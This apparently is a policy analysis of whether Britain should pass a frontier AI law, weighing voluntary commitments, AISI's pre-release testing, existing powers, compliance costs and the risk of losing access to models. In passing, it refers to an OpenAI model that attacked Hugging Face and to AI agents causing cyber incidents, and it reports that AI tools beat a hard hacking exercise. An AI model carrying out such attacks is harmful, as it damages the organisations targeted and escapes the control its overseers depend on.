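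Ministers were slow to choose. Narayan (2026) wrote on 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, senior officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act, according to Byrne's statement in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The amendment on AI and cyber security followed within a week.

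On 30 November, Burnham set out four principles for an agreement among the G20 countries. People must be able to control AI at every level and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how well developers manage those risks. Governments should aim to get the most benefit from AI. Byrne (2026) published their exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He told Burnham that the principles echoed the report by Byrne's committee. Burnham offered them as the start of an international conversation and did not propose a British bill.

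The sensible test is whether suitable measures exist. If the condition required ministers to have chosen a measure, they could prevent it from ever being met by not deciding. Suitable measures very probably exist for access to models, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but the condition is not yet met for licences and legal limits on risk.

### Whether companies kept their promises

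AISI depends on voluntary cooperation in three ways. A company has to let testers use its model, the results have to reach people outside the company, and the company has to act if the results are bad. Companies have cooperated most on access and promised least about acting on results.

The House of Commons science committee reported in May 2024 that AISI had been unable to get access to some developers' models to test them before release. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, the committee regarded a refusal of access as a breach of the agreement made at Bletchley Park. That view was too strong, because the companies at Bletchley had not promised to hand over any particular model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had told Politico in April that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

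The commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific about the companies' own conduct. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), the companies would decide for themselves what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

The signatories promised much less about outside testers. They would explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing their models. They would take account of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by the government of the country where each company had its headquarters, which for most signatories was not the UK.

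The wording soon mattered in a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer summarises a model's tests and limitations. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. TIME reported that Google had given AISI the model only after releasing it to the public. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

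The parliamentarians were right that people were using a leading model for weeks before they could read about its safety tests, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of transparency. But the commitments made in Seoul set no deadline for publishing test results and did not entitle AISI to see a model before launch. Google may therefore have technically kept its promise, but the promise was too weak to be much use.

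AISI's access has improved a great deal since then. By June 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, and the largest American developers were giving it models before release. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that one recent test found two OpenAI tools could beat the institute's hardest hacking exercise in five hours. A testing body can't get results like that without the companies' cooperation.

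Access can still be partial. METR, an independent American evaluator, had only limited access to information about OpenAI's o3 model, which made its results hard to interpret, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. A government can also stop a company from giving access, whether or not the company keeps its word. British officials were about to be blocked from testing advanced American models when the White House reversed the decision in October 2026, according to newspaper reports cited by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

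The record on publication is mixed. AISI and its American counterpart published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. But the government treats many details of AISI's dealings with developers as confidential, and companies can also limit what other evaluators publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Security may justify such redactions, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

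Companies have also acted on some findings. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to repairs. Repairing a safeguard costs a company much less than delaying a launch, so these repairs are weak evidence of what a company would do if testers advised it not to release a model at all. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public, but that was its own decision. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

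Developers that have made no promises to Britain are a greater worry. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese makers of open models, were not among the 16 companies that made commitments in Seoul. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that cheap open-weight models from China are easy to adopt, hard to control once released, and could become widely embedded in the British economy.

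Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked in a letter to Narayan on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

The condition about voluntary measures is probably met if "all relevant parties" includes every developer whose powerful models people in Britain can use, which is the more sensible reading. If it covers only the American companies that work with AISI, it is much less clear whether the condition is met, because those companies cooperated better in 2026 than most critics had expected in 2024.

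### Powers that already exist

The next condition was that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. The strongest argument that they can rests on the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which Parliament passed after the conditions were written. It lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. Rough reports that ministers had not used the power by October. Opponents of a new bill can reasonably ask why ministers have not tried it first.

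The power seems poorly suited to the dangers that concerned AISI. Regulations about illegal images could require a developer to prevent its model from producing them. It would be harder to justify using the same power to make a company show its model to testers, or to regulate how it uses a model internally before release. A court might overturn regulations that went so far beyond Parliament's main purpose.

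Several of the committee's ten gaps are powers that do not exist, including powers to demand a model, require a report and stop a release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI as a whole "patchy and confused". After the summer's incidents, the government announced a new team to respond when AI agents cause cyber incidents. The team could help a hospital recover from an attack, but it would not oblige the developer to tell anyone that its model caused the attack.

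If the October 2026 clause becomes law and works as ministers hope, existing powers may be enough to deal with cyber-attacks on essential services. They would still not cover other dangers, or a model that a company uses only on its own premises.

Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds has nonetheless defended the current system, saying that Britain relies on oversight by sector (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). But no sector regulator could have inspected the OpenAI model before it attacked Hugging Face. The condition is therefore met for testing and control before release (high confidence).

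### What a law would cost

The last condition was that a law should significantly reduce risk without unduly harming innovation and competition. It is too early to tell whether foreign laws have discouraged anyone from starting a company or building a model. The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, and California's only since January 2026.

Older forecasts do not help much. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its proposed AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average €170,000 high-risk AI system, and that checks would add another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of about 5% to 9% of the system's cost. But the estimate covered systems for particular uses, such as recruitment, and lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models later.

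The companies' own behaviour is more useful evidence. Anthropic supported California's law, and most of the leading developers signed the EU's code of practice on safety. American companies have continued to release new models since both sets of rules took effect. California's main duty, to follow a published safety framework, is probably a small burden on the biggest developers, because they had already promised to do so. For the same reason, it may not reduce risk much, except at companies that would otherwise have done less.

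A British law would cover few businesses. Four developers gave evidence to MPs in October 2026, ten attended the session on testing at Bletchley Park, and 16 signed the Seoul commitments, so the likely number is somewhere in that range. Suppose it covered 16, and each had to employ 20 more people at a cost of $500,000 a year per person:

20 × $500,000 = $10 million for each company

16 × $10 million = $160 million in total

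A hypothetical fixed cost of $10 million would be 2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the size above which California and New York impose their full duties. It would be 0.1% for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The threat to competition is that a fixed cost a large company would barely notice could be a real burden to a smaller rival.

Some rules may also save developers money. Gilbert + Tobin's *What makes good AI law* summarises an expert report for California, which argued that companies that publish independently verified safety information would be better protected from lawsuits. Uncertainty is also a burden. In a House of Lords debate in January (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a speaker complained that companies had to prepare for potentially heavy-handed measures while the government left them "in a state of flux". Developers might find a clear and modest law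 easier to plan around than two more years of unclear signals from the government.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee goes further and argues that safety rules would help the economy, because people will not use AI widely unless they trust it. It cites estimates that AI could add up to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in British productivity, worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output. Those estimates do not account for whether regulation would increase or reduce the gain. If a law caused Britain to lose even 1% of it, the loss would be up to £380 million a year, more than the whole compliance bill in the example above. The strongest economic objection to a British law is therefore that it might drive the best models away.

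### The risk of losing access

Reynolds made that objection on the BBC on 6 December 2026. He said the challenge would be if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He thought that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that no country could pass such a law on its own. He argued that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Constantin also reports that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were set up.

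There is a real risk that binding rules would lead developers to withdraw from the British market. Britain depends on models built abroad, and their developers could leave without losing most of their revenue. Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would not offer its next models for handling images as well as text in the EU, because regulation there was too unpredictable. A withdrawal would also leave some of the dangers in place, since a criminal abroad could still use a model to attack British companies that had lost access to it.

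Meta's decision supports Reynolds less than it first appears to. Meta was mainly worried about European data protection law, yet it planned to release the same models in Britain, which has an almost identical law, because it expected clearer answers from British regulators. Companies may care as much about knowing how a regulator will apply a rule as about how strict the rule is.

Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU, California and New York have all passed laws on frontier AI without waiting for an international agreement, so Reynolds was wrong if he meant that no government can act alone. But they have advantages that Britain lacks, since the EU is a much larger market and California is home to many of the companies it regulates.

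Britain could lower the risk of companies leaving its market by asking mostly for what they already provide elsewhere. A developer that sends the European Commission a report on a model's risks could send the same report to London, so this requirement alone would be unlikely to drive it away. Compulsory testing by AISI is harder because it would give a foreign government a right to examine a company's most valuable secrets, and the White House has already shown that it may object.

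Officials' fears for AISI are a good reason to keep testing and enforcement apart. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow, flexible bill on frontier AI that leaves technical details for later. It also recommends that AISI be independent but have no regulatory powers, so that it remains a trusted technical body. Separation would not solve the problem entirely, because a developer that expects AISI to pass bad results to a regulator may still share less than it does now.

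The loss-of-access argument also has no obvious limit. If the mere possibility of withdrawal were enough to rule out a law, foreign companies could veto British safety rules, and that power would grow as the country relied more on their models. Ministers who use the argument ought to explain which duties they think would drive companies away, and why the same companies have stayed in Europe.

Reynolds's position is also awkward for his own government. Six days earlier, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) had reported Burnham's call for humans always to retain control of AI systems, and independent verification was one of his four principles. MI6's chief, Blaise Metreweli, had also just called for testing before release to become the norm. Ministers could reconcile these statements by first seeking an international agreement on testing. Until they got one,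 verification would depend on each developer's consent.

The fifth condition is probably met for duties to report incidents and to share documents that companies already produce for other governments. The costs look small and few companies would have reason to leave, though the reduction in risk is uncertain. Nobody has yet shown that the benefits of compulsory testing with a power to block releases, if Britain imposed it alone, would outweigh the risk of losing access. A leading developer's response when the European Commission first demands access to a model will be a much better guide to that risk than the predictions of ministers or companies.
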